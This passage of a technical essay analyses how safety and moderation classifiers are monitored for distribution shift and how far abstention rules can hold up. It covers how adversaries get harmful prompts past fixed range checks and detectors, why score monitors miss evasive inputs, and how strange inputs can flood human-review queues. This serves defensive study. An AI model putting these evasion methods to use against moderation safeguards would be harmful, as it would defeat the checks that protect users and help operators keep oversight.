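Any test that updates its reference can miss a slow drift for the same reason. Leong kept the reference fixed in the main experiment, but recommends a rolling one for long deployments where harmless drift would otherwise cause constant alarms. An operator can use both, with a rolling reference to detect sudden changes and a fixed one from the classifier's last calibration to measure how far the traffic has moved in total.

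### Harmless shifts and harm without a shift

A change in the inputs does not always matter. Podkopaev and Ramdas call a shift harmful if it raises the classifier's error rate, or another measure of loss, by more than a chosen tolerance. They corrupted images of handwritten digits in several ways and tested whether the error rate rose by more than 10 percentage points. The only consistently harmful change was moving the digit within the image, which people would probably find the easiest to ignore. When they added fog to photographs, only the most severe of three levels consistently did enough harm to raise an alarm.

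Concept shift is the opposite case, in which the inputs stay the same but the correct labels change. Suppose users ask where to buy a certain chemical in 2% of a chatbot's prompts, and the government then bans its sale to the public. If users keep asking as before, a moderation model that labels these prompts safe is now wrong on an extra 2% of its traffic.

A monitor that uses only inputs cannot detect this, just as it cannot detect a rewritten safety policy. The prompts, the model's scores and its hidden values all have the same distributions as before the ban, so the monitor raises alarms only at its usual false-alarm rate. The same limit applies to guarantees. Unless we assume that the relationship between inputs and labels is unchanged, a bound on the new error rate has to include a term that unlabelled data cannot determine (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026, *Certified Learning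 Under Distribution Shift*).

### High confidence after a collapse

Some shifts change a classifier's confidence much less than its accuracy. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, trained a toxicity classifier on embeddings, the vectors a language model computes from online comments. They then added random noise to the embeddings, without retraining the classifier, to imitate an update of the language model.

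The classifier's AUROC fell from 0.85 to about 0.50 and its accuracy fell to 51.7%, but its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. Of its errors, 72% had confidence above 0.8, so a system that abstained when confidence was below 0.8 would have missed most of them.

Sahoo and colleagues' formula for random noise implies a much larger change than they describe. They call the noise tiny, at about 2% of an embedding's length or a rotation of 1 degree. But the formula adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of the 896 numbers in an embedding of length 1. The noise vector then has a length of about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6, which rotates the embedding by about 31 degrees.

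They report a similar collapse when they added the same vector to every embedding. This is surprising because the addition changes every logit by nearly the same amount and should barely affect the order of the scores. They warn that their simulated drift may not resemble real updates. In Shire and Kim's tests with real updates, a probe's threshold often stopped working, but the AUROC fell much less in the examples given earlier.

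The experiment still shows why confidence is a poor measure of harm. A monitor would probably notice the 0.12 fall in average confidence. With two classes, confidence lies between 0.5 and 1, so the average over 100 prompts has a standard deviation of at most 0.025, and the fall is nearly five times that. But an operator who used the new average to estimate accuracy would expect 73%, when the classifier was doing little better than guessing.

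### Measuring harm with labels

The most direct way to detect harm is to label some of the traffic and count errors. Podkopaev and Ramdas turned this into a test that an operator can check after every label:

1. Compute an upper confidence bound U on the error rate before deployment.
2. After each new label, compute a lower confidence bound L on the average error rate since deployment. This bound has to hold at all times simultaneously.
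3. Raise an alarm if L exceeds U plus the tolerance.

If the average error rate never rises by more than the tolerance, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most a chosen δ. This holds for any kind of shift, including concept shift, as long as the labels are correct and represent the traffic.

The test can be slow if harm begins late, because it averages over the whole deployment. Suppose U is 7.5% and the tolerance is 5 percentage points, so L has to exceed 12.5%. If the classifier is wrong on 5% of its first 10,000 labelled inputs and 25% after that, its average error rate takes another 6,000 labelled inputs to reach 12.5%, and L reaches it later.

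Starting a new test with every input removes this problem but gives a weaker guarantee: the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ inputs. For that minimum to be 100,000 inputs, δ has to be 0.00001. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes another method for detecting such changes, with a shorter expected delay for larger increases in loss.

When harmful prompts are rare, estimating how many the classifier misses requires labelling a lot of prompts. If 1 prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 contains about one harmful prompt. That sample can show whether the classifier has started to block too many harmless prompts, but it gives almost no information about how many harmful ones the classifier misses.

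### Measuring harm with fewer labels

A stronger model can supply extra labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few true labels with many synthetic ones from another model. Suppose the error rate on the unlabelled inputs is 12% when measured with synthetic labels. On the inputs with true labels, the error rate is 15% when measured with those labels and 11% when measured with synthetic ones. The method adds the difference of 4 percentage points to the 12%, giving an estimate of 16%.

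This correction keeps the estimate unbiased even if the synthetic labels are poor, though good labels make the estimate more precise. The test therefore has the same kind of false-alarm guarantee as Podkopaev and Ramdas's.

Zhang and colleagues gave their monitor one true label and 15 unlabelled inputs at each step. As they gradually added noise to photographs, the true error rate crossed the limit at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the true labels raised one at about step 800. A monitor that used no labels raised no alarm during the test.

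On questions for a language model, the limit was crossed at step 280, and the two alarms came at about steps 500 and 530. The synthetic labels thus shortened the delay by 12% to 20%. These tests generally allowed a 25% probability of a false alarm, so an operator who wanted fewer false alarms would have to wait longer.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor that needs no labels after deployment. A second model predicts the classifier's error on each input, and the monitor tracks the share of inputs whose predicted error is above a threshold. The predictions only have to separate high errors from low ones. In one set of tests, the predictions explained at most 26% of the variation in the errors, but the monitor still detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false.

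The monitor did less well on natural shifts. The researchers trained income classifiers on 2014 census data from individual US states and applied them to other states and later years. The monitor detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. Its guarantee also holds only if the share of inputs wrongly flagged as high-error does not grow after deployment. An operator cannot check this without labels.

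*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) presents another method for models that classify tables of data. It briefly retrains the model's final part to contradict the model's own predictions on a new batch while staying correct on a set of familiar, labelled examples. These two goals conflict less on a batch that the model handles badly than on a familiar one, so the loss on the labelled examples ends up lower. An unusually low loss triggers the alarm.

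Across 14 datasets, this method detected harmful shifts at least as well as the alternatives and raised markedly fewer alarms on harmless ones. The proof that the loss falls applies only to extreme shifts, and it relies on a condition that did not hold on any of the ten datasets where the researchers checked it.

Neither of these methods would react to the ban on the chemical, because the ban changes nothing that they measure.

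## Adversarial inputs and what abstention can guarantee

None of the shifts described so far involved someone trying to fool the classifier. An adversary looks for inputs that the classifier gets wrong and sends those, so a method's performance on ordinary shift is weak evidence of how well it will work against one.

### Why a range check cannot stop an adversary

The argument has three premises.

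1. The box is a fixed region. It accepts the same input however often the input arrives and whoever sends it.
2. The classifier mislabels some inputs inside the box.
3. An adversary can find one of those inputs and send it.

If all three hold, the adversary can get a wrong label past the check as often as they like.

The second premise usually follows from the check's false-alarm rate. Suppose the classifier mislabels a share e of normal inputs and the check rejects a share r. Even if the classifier mislabelled every rejected input, a share of at least e − r would be mislabelled and accepted. The CIFAR-10 network that Guérin and colleagues tested misclassified 6.3% of test images. A range check that rejects 1% of those images therefore accepts misclassified images amounting to at least 5.3% of the test set, or 530 of 10,000. An adversary can send any of these images unaltered. The calculation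 doesn't depend on the shape of the accepted region, so it applies to any fixed rule that rejects fewer normal inputs than the classifier mislabels.

A tighter box helps only to the extent that it removes errors. To remove all of them here, it would have to reject at least 6.3% of normal images and pick exactly the right ones. In the runway experiment, the check on logits rejected 10.6% of images and caught only a fifth of the errors.

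Keeping the limits secret makes little difference, because ordinary inputs and slight variations on them fall within the limits. Secrecy matters more when an attack needs an extreme value, because the adversary must guess how extreme it can be. But if the system visibly abstains, the adversary can learn something about the limits from every reply.

The third premise can fail for a while if the adversary cannot see the labels or has few attempts. In moderation, though, the adversary can usually infer the label from whether the system refuses or answers.

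If an engineer proves that the classifier is right everywhere in the box, the second premise is false and the range check becomes a real safeguard. This is feasible when the right answer has a formula, as it does for a classifier that judges from distance and height whether an aircraft is on an acceptable approach path, but nobody has such a formula for harmful text. Many proofs about neural networks establish the weaker result that the label stays the same within a small distance of a given input. If the classifier mislabels that input, the proof shows only that it mislabels nearby inputs too.

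### Why the learner must see the test inputs

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, studied a learner that trains on inputs from one distribution, P, and then receives arbitrary test inputs. If it has to label every test input, its accuracy can't be guaranteed, because some inputs may be so far from the training data that the data doesn't determine their labels. Also, if the classifier mislabels even one input, an adversary can send it repeatedly until nearly every answer is wrong.

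Abstention solves the first problem but not necessarily the second. An abstention rule that is fixed before the test inputs arrive will accept the repeated input every time if it accepts it once. The learning algorithm therefore needs the unlabeled test inputs before it selects which to answer.

A one-dimensional example shows how this helps. Suppose the unsafe numbers form an unknown interval, and all n training numbers happen to be safe. The unsafe interval must then lie between two neighbouring training numbers, below the lowest or above the highest. Every new number also falls in one of these regions, so a learner that has seen no test inputs cannot rule out that the number is unsafe.

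A learner that sees n test numbers can count how many fall in each gap between training numbers. If it abstains on any gap with more than 20 test numbers and answers "safe" elsewhere, it makes at most 20 errors, because the whole unsafe interval lies in one gap. It also rarely abstains when the test numbers come from the training distribution, because the probability that the 21 numbers following a given training number are all test numbers is then less than 1 in 2 million.

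### Abstaining where consistent classifiers disagree

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea to any class of classifiers with a finite VC dimension d, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers with p features, d is p + 1.

1. Train a classifier h that labels every training example correctly.
2. Among all the classifiers in the class that also label every training example correctly, find the one that disagrees with h on the most test inputs.
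3. If they disagree on at most a share ε of the test inputs, stop.
4. Otherwise, abstain on every input where the two disagree, and return to step 2 with the remaining inputs.

The proof assumes that the true rule belongs to the class and labels every training example correctly, so it is one of the candidates in step 2. When the algorithm stops, h therefore disagrees with the true rule on at most a share ε of the test inputs, whatever those inputs are. Each round removes more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

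Rejectron never abstains on a training example, which means it seldom abstains on new inputs from P. With n training examples and n test inputs, the share of normal inputs it rejects is at most

(1/n) · ((2d/ε) log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ)),

with probability at least 1 − δ. A smaller ε allows fewer errors but more abstentions. Setting ε to √(2d log₂(2n)/n) + log₂(1/δ)/n keeps both shares at or below ε. For a linear classifier with ten features and a million training examples, this is about 2.1%.

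The adversary may know the training data, the classifier and the algorithm, and may replace any number of test inputs. In this setting, the rejection limit applies to the original test inputs, so the adversary cannot make the system abstain on many of the inputs it leaves unaltered.

The guarantee is still weak for a safety classifier in two ways. First, it limits errors as a share of all test inputs, so if the system abstains on 90% of them, an error rate of 2.1% means a selective risk of 21%. Second, it allows many errors at scale, since 2.1% of a million test inputs is about 21,000. The algorithm stops an adversary from repeating one error without limit, but someone who needs to get only one harmful prompt through could still succeed.

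The guarantee also does not limit the total number of abstentions. If the test inputs come from a distribution Q, the share rejected is at most the share rejected under P plus the total variation distance between P and Q. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of inputs. If P and Q do not overlap, the distance is 1, and the system may abstain on everything.

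Goldwasser and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten letters. Half of the test set consisted of near-copies of a few images that a classifier had mislabelled. SelectiveNet, a selective classifier that fixes its abstention rule during training, had an error rate of 77% on this set. Its error rate was 0.8% on another test set, in which half of the letters were upper-case although the training letters had all been lower-case. A simplified version of the new approach trains a second classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, and rejects those that are clearly test inputs. It made few errors on both sets and rejected few normal letters. But thousands of near-copies are easy to recognise as a group, so the experiment gives little evidence of how the approach would perform against an adversary who varies the inputs more.

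### A fixed loss for each abstention

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, use Chow's setting, where an error has a loss of 1 and an abstention has a loss of c. Their algorithm considers every classifier in the class that fits the training data, since any of them could be the true rule, and chooses abstentions to minimise the largest possible loss across them.

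Suppose h labels 100 test inputs "safe" and c is 0.1. If another consistent classifier labels all 100 "unsafe", answering on all of them could lead to a loss of 100, while abstaining on all of them has a loss of 10, so the algorithm abstains. Now suppose each input has some consistent classifier that disagrees with h, but no consistent classifier disagrees with h on more than one input. Answering on all 100 then has a loss of at most 1, so the algorithm answers. A rule that abstained whenever the training data left a label undetermined would abstain on all 100 inputs in both cases.

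If an adversary alters a share γ of the test inputs, the average loss is at most

cγ + (2d log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ))/n,

with probability at least 1 − δ. The reasoning is short:

1. One available option is to abstain on exactly the altered inputs. This has a loss of cγ, plus a small loss for errors on the unaltered ones.
2. The algorithm doesn't know which inputs are altered, but it picks the option with the smallest worst-case loss, which can be no larger than the worst-case loss of that option.
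3. The true rule is among the classifiers considered, so the actual loss is no larger than the worst case.

With ten features, a million training examples, c = 0.1 and 10% of inputs altered, the average loss is at most about 0.0105. Abstaining on the altered inputs accounts for all but 0.0005 of this. For natural shift, the total variation distance replaces γ, and the bound applies to the expected loss.

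The second term shrinks as 1/n, whereas Rejectron's limit shrinks only as 1/√n. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the slower rate is unavoidable for some classes when an algorithm has to limit both errors on Q and rejections on P. Kalai and Kanade avoid this rate by minimising a single loss on the test inputs.

### Inputs that arrive one at a time

Both algorithms need a batch of test inputs. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) introduced a model for inputs that arrive one at a time. In each round, the input is either a clean draw from a fixed distribution or one chosen by an adversary. The learner answers or abstains, and then sees the correct label. Errors always count against the learner, but abstentions count only when the input was clean.

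Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, improved on the original results. If the learner knows the distribution of clean inputs, then over T rounds and for any β above 0 that the operator chooses,

- the number of errors is at most d log(1 + β) / log(4/3);
- the expected number of abstentions on clean inputs is at most 2T/β.

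For a linear classifier with ten features, a million rounds and β = T, the learner is guaranteed to make at most 528 errors and to abstain on an average of at most two clean inputs. These limits hold however many inputs the adversary injects, even if the adversary adapts to the learner's answers.

The method tracks how much the rules that fit all the labels so far could still disagree, measured by Σ β^k ρ_k, where ρ_k is the probability that those rules could label k new clean inputs in every possible way. For each input, it calculates what this measure would become under each of the two labels. If both values are large, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label with the larger value, so an error reduces the measure to at most three quarters of its previous value. The number of errors is limited because the measure starts at (1 + β)^d or less and never falls below 1.

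An operator seldom knows the distribution of clean inputs. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first guarantee that holds without this knowledge for every class of finite VC dimension. Their bounds on errors and on abstentions on clean inputs both grow roughly as T^(3/4). Blanchard and colleagues reduced this rate to √(dT), about 3,300 in the example, ignoring constant factors, and proved that no algorithm can do better in general by more than a constant factor.

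These results assume that the adversary fixes the injected inputs in advance. If the adversary adapts, the guarantees cover only some classes of classifiers. Linear classifiers are among them, but their bound includes a term proportional to p⁵ log⁵ T, which far exceeds a million in the example. It is still an open question whether comparable guarantees exist for every class of finite VC dimension.

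The learner also needs correct labels. Blanchard and colleagues' motivating example is a processor that predicts which way a program will branch and soon gets the correct answer. Their results extend to a learner that receives the label only when it answers. A moderation service with human reviewers gets correct labels mainly for the prompts on which its classifier abstains, which is nearly the opposite situation.

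### Computational cost

In its second step, Rejectron builds a dataset with many copies of each training example and one copy of each test input, and labels each test input with the opposite of h's answer. It then has to find the classifier that makes the fewest errors on this dataset. For many simple classes of classifiers this problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time.

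Other algorithms might avoid that search, but the underlying task is also hard. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) showed that this task is computationally equivalent to learning with arbitrary label noise in one of the two classes. Under standard assumptions, that problem is harder than learning from clean labels and easier than learning with arbitrary noise in both classes.

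Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that rejecting an entire test set is no easier than rejecting single inputs if the training distribution can be anything. An efficient algorithm for either task then gives an efficient algorithm for the other. It follows that even linear classifiers are hard to learn in both settings, because an efficient algorithm would also solve a long-standing open problem in learning theory.

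There are two known ways around this. One is to assume a convenient distribution for the training data. For linear classifiers and normally distributed training data, *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in p^(log(1/ε)), where p is the number of features. The other is to let the learner obtain labels for inputs it chooses before it receives the test set. Klivans and colleagues showed that this makes linear classifiers efficient to learn under any distribution. A moderation team can label extra prompts, but an algorithm that works on hidden activations may require a label for a vector that corresponds to no prompt.

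### Whether a deployed classifier can meet the conditions

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running a detector of offensive images once a day and flagging its rejections for inspection. A daily check works for posts that the operator can remove later, but not for a chatbot, which cannot take back an answer, or a runway detector, which must give a position during the landing.

A second obstacle is the amount of data these guarantees need. A linear probe on 4,096 hidden values has a VC dimension of 4,097. With a million labelled prompts, Rejectron's limit on errors and rejections is 41%, and lowering it to 5% takes about 90 million labelled prompts and as many unlabelled ones. The second term in Kalai and Kanade's limit is 0.17 with a million prompts, which is higher than the average loss of 0.1 from abstaining on every prompt. These limits are worst-case, so real performance may be much better,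 but an operator who counts on that is relying on experiments rather than the guarantee.

The assumption that the true rule belongs to the class is probably false for moderation. If a harmful prompt and a harmless one have the same hidden values, no function of those values labels both correctly. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that when even the best classifier in the class has an error rate of up to η, no algorithm can guarantee to keep both errors and rejections below √(η/8), which is 5% when η is 2%. The guarantee also requires the labelling rule to stay the same between training and use, so it no longer holds if the safety policy is rewritten.

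A small classifier that screens tables of records overnight comes closest to meeting these conditions. In other deployments, an operator can use the simplified method from the letter experiment and train a classifier to tell recent traffic from training data. Inputs that this classifier easily tells apart from the training data are worth reviewing, although the guarantee no longer applies.

### Detectors against informed attackers

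A detector, like the classifier, is a fixed function of the input, so an attacker who knows about it can look for inputs that fool both. Good results against attackers who ignored the detector may not hold against attackers who target it. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed all ten of the proposed adversarial-example detectors they examined. The OOD benchmarks in earlier sections don't test for such attacks, because nobody chose their inputs to fool the detector under test.

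Monitoring the classifier's own scores has a similar weakness, because a successful attack makes harmful inputs score like harmless ones. When Leong streamed inputs optimised to evade one moderation classifier, a monitor of that classifier's scores missed the shift in 38 of 40 runs. A second classifier, which the attack had not targeted, flagged many such inputs but not all.

Some detectors provably keep rejecting an unfamiliar input after small changes to it. The simplest example is nearest-neighbour distance on raw inputs. By the triangle inequality, changing an input by a length r changes its distance to any training example by at most r. If the threshold is 10, an input at distance 36 from its nearest training example stays rejected after any change shorter than 26. A range check gives a similar guarantee. If one of an input's values is 5 above its limit, the input stays rejected unless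 that value changes by at least 5.

For distances between hidden features, the proof also has to establish a limit on how far a change in the input can move the features. Suppose each of 12 layers can at most double the length of a change. After all 12, the change could be up to 4,096 times its original length, so a change of 0.01 could in principle move the features by 41. This exceeds the margin of 26, so the proof fails even if no real change moves the features nearly that far. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, note that such approximations accumulate across a transformer's layers until the results are too loose to be informative. They also note that text has no natural equivalent of a small change in pixel values.

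Even a successful proof covers only small changes to inputs that the detector already rejects. It doesn't protect against errors on familiar inputs or adversaries who make large changes. Goldwasser and colleagues cite research on explicit images online, which found that people evaded detectors with conspicuous distortions.

### Checking whole regions of harmful content

Kezins and colleagues tried to prove that a guardrail flags every point in a region of harmful content. Their three-step method keeps approximations from accumulating by checking only the classifier's final calculation. In the classifiers they studied, a transformer turns the prompt into a hidden vector x, and the final calculation, σ(w·x + b), gives the estimated probability of harm.

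1. Collect the hidden vectors of known harmful prompts and draw a box around them, after rotating the axes to make the box tighter.
2. Find the corner with the lowest logit. For each coordinate, this is the lower limit if the weight is positive and the upper limit if it is negative.
3. If the output at that corner is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box, because the sigmoid always rises with the logit.

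Suppose two hidden values have weights 2 and −1, with no bias, and the box runs from 1 to 3 on the first and from 0 to 1.5 on the second. The lowest logit is 2 × 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, which gives an output of 0.62. This proves that the output stays above a threshold of 0.5 everywhere in the box, but the proof fails for a threshold of 0.8. The calculation is exact and takes time proportional to the number of hidden values.

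Kezins and colleagues trained guardrails based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B and built boxes from 10,000 toxic texts. The check failed for all three guardrails, whether they used a single box or one box per cluster. They describe this as proof of safety holes. But some of the texts used to build the boxes already had outputs between 0.002 and 0.070, far below every threshold. The check must fail for any box that contains a missed example, so ordinary testing on those 10,000 texts would have revealed the same problem.

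The boxes were also a poor description of harm. In a separate test, a single box built from 9,900 texts contained only 23% of new toxic texts for Llama. Kezins and colleagues attribute this to Llama spreading harmful content over a wide region. The number of dimensions may be explanation enough. By the false-alarm bound for range checks, a box with 4,096 values and 9,900 examples can miss up to 83% of new examples from the same source, and this one missed 77%. (The bound assumes fixed axes, whereas the researchers fitted the rotation to the same texts.)

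As an alternative, they fitted one or more multivariate bell curves to the harmful vectors and calculated what share of the fitted distribution the classifier would flag. The table compares this estimate with results on 100 toxic and 100 harmless test texts. The balanced threshold gives the best trade-off between the two kinds of error, and the cautious one is low enough to catch all 100 toxic texts.

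| Guardrail | Toxic texts caught, balanced | Estimated share, balanced | Estimated share, cautious | Harmless texts flagged, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86% | 55% | 100% | 59% |
| GPT-2 | 85% | 90% | 98% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 80% | 80% | 3% |

The estimates are accurate only if the bell curves fit the classifier's outputs well. BERT's estimated 55% is far below the 86% it caught in testing. Its estimate of 100% at the cautious threshold of 0.13 cannot be exactly right either, because some known toxic texts had outputs of 0.07 or less.

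Even if a box passed the check, the proof would cover only harmful prompts whose hidden vectors fall inside it, not a kind of harm missing from the examples or a disguised request that the transformer maps elsewhere. A failed check is also hard to act on, because nobody can turn the failing vector back into a prompt. The method can't show that the guardrail is right everywhere it answers, and refuting the argument against range checks would require that.

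### Forcing the system to abstain

An adversary may also want to make the system abstain. This is easy when the system abstains on unusual inputs, since a harmless but strange input is enough. What the adversary gains depends on the fallback.

If the system allows an input when the classifier abstains, an attacker can get a harmful prompt through by making it look strange enough to cause abstention. If the system blocks the input instead, an attacker can deny service to other people by placing strange text in a document or web page that the system reads for them. If a less capable model answers instead, those people get worse answers.

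Human review has limited capacity. In the earlier example, a moderation model received a million prompts and abstained on 50,750, of which 800 were harmful. Suppose reviewers can handle 60,000 prompts in the same period, and an adversary adds 20,000 strange but harmless ones. The queue grows to 70,750, and about 15% of it goes unreviewed. If the reviewers pick prompts at random, they miss about 120 of the 800 harmful ones. Allowing the unreviewed prompts lets those 120 through, while blocking all the unreviewed prompts also blocks about 7,600 harmless ones from ordinary users.

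The theoretical guarantees mostly leave this out. The models for streams assign no loss to abstaining on an injected input, so a learner that abstains on every injected input has a perfect record even if the review queue overflows. Kalai and Kanade do count these abstentions, and the cγ in their bound grows with the share of inputs that the adversary alters. But they assume that every abstention has the same loss, when the loss is higher if the review pushes another prompt out of the queue.

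A limit on reviews per account stops a sender with one account from filling the queue, but not a sender with many. An operator might instead raise the OOD threshold to shorten the queue, but the system would then answer more of the unusual inputs it was supposed to send to reviewers.
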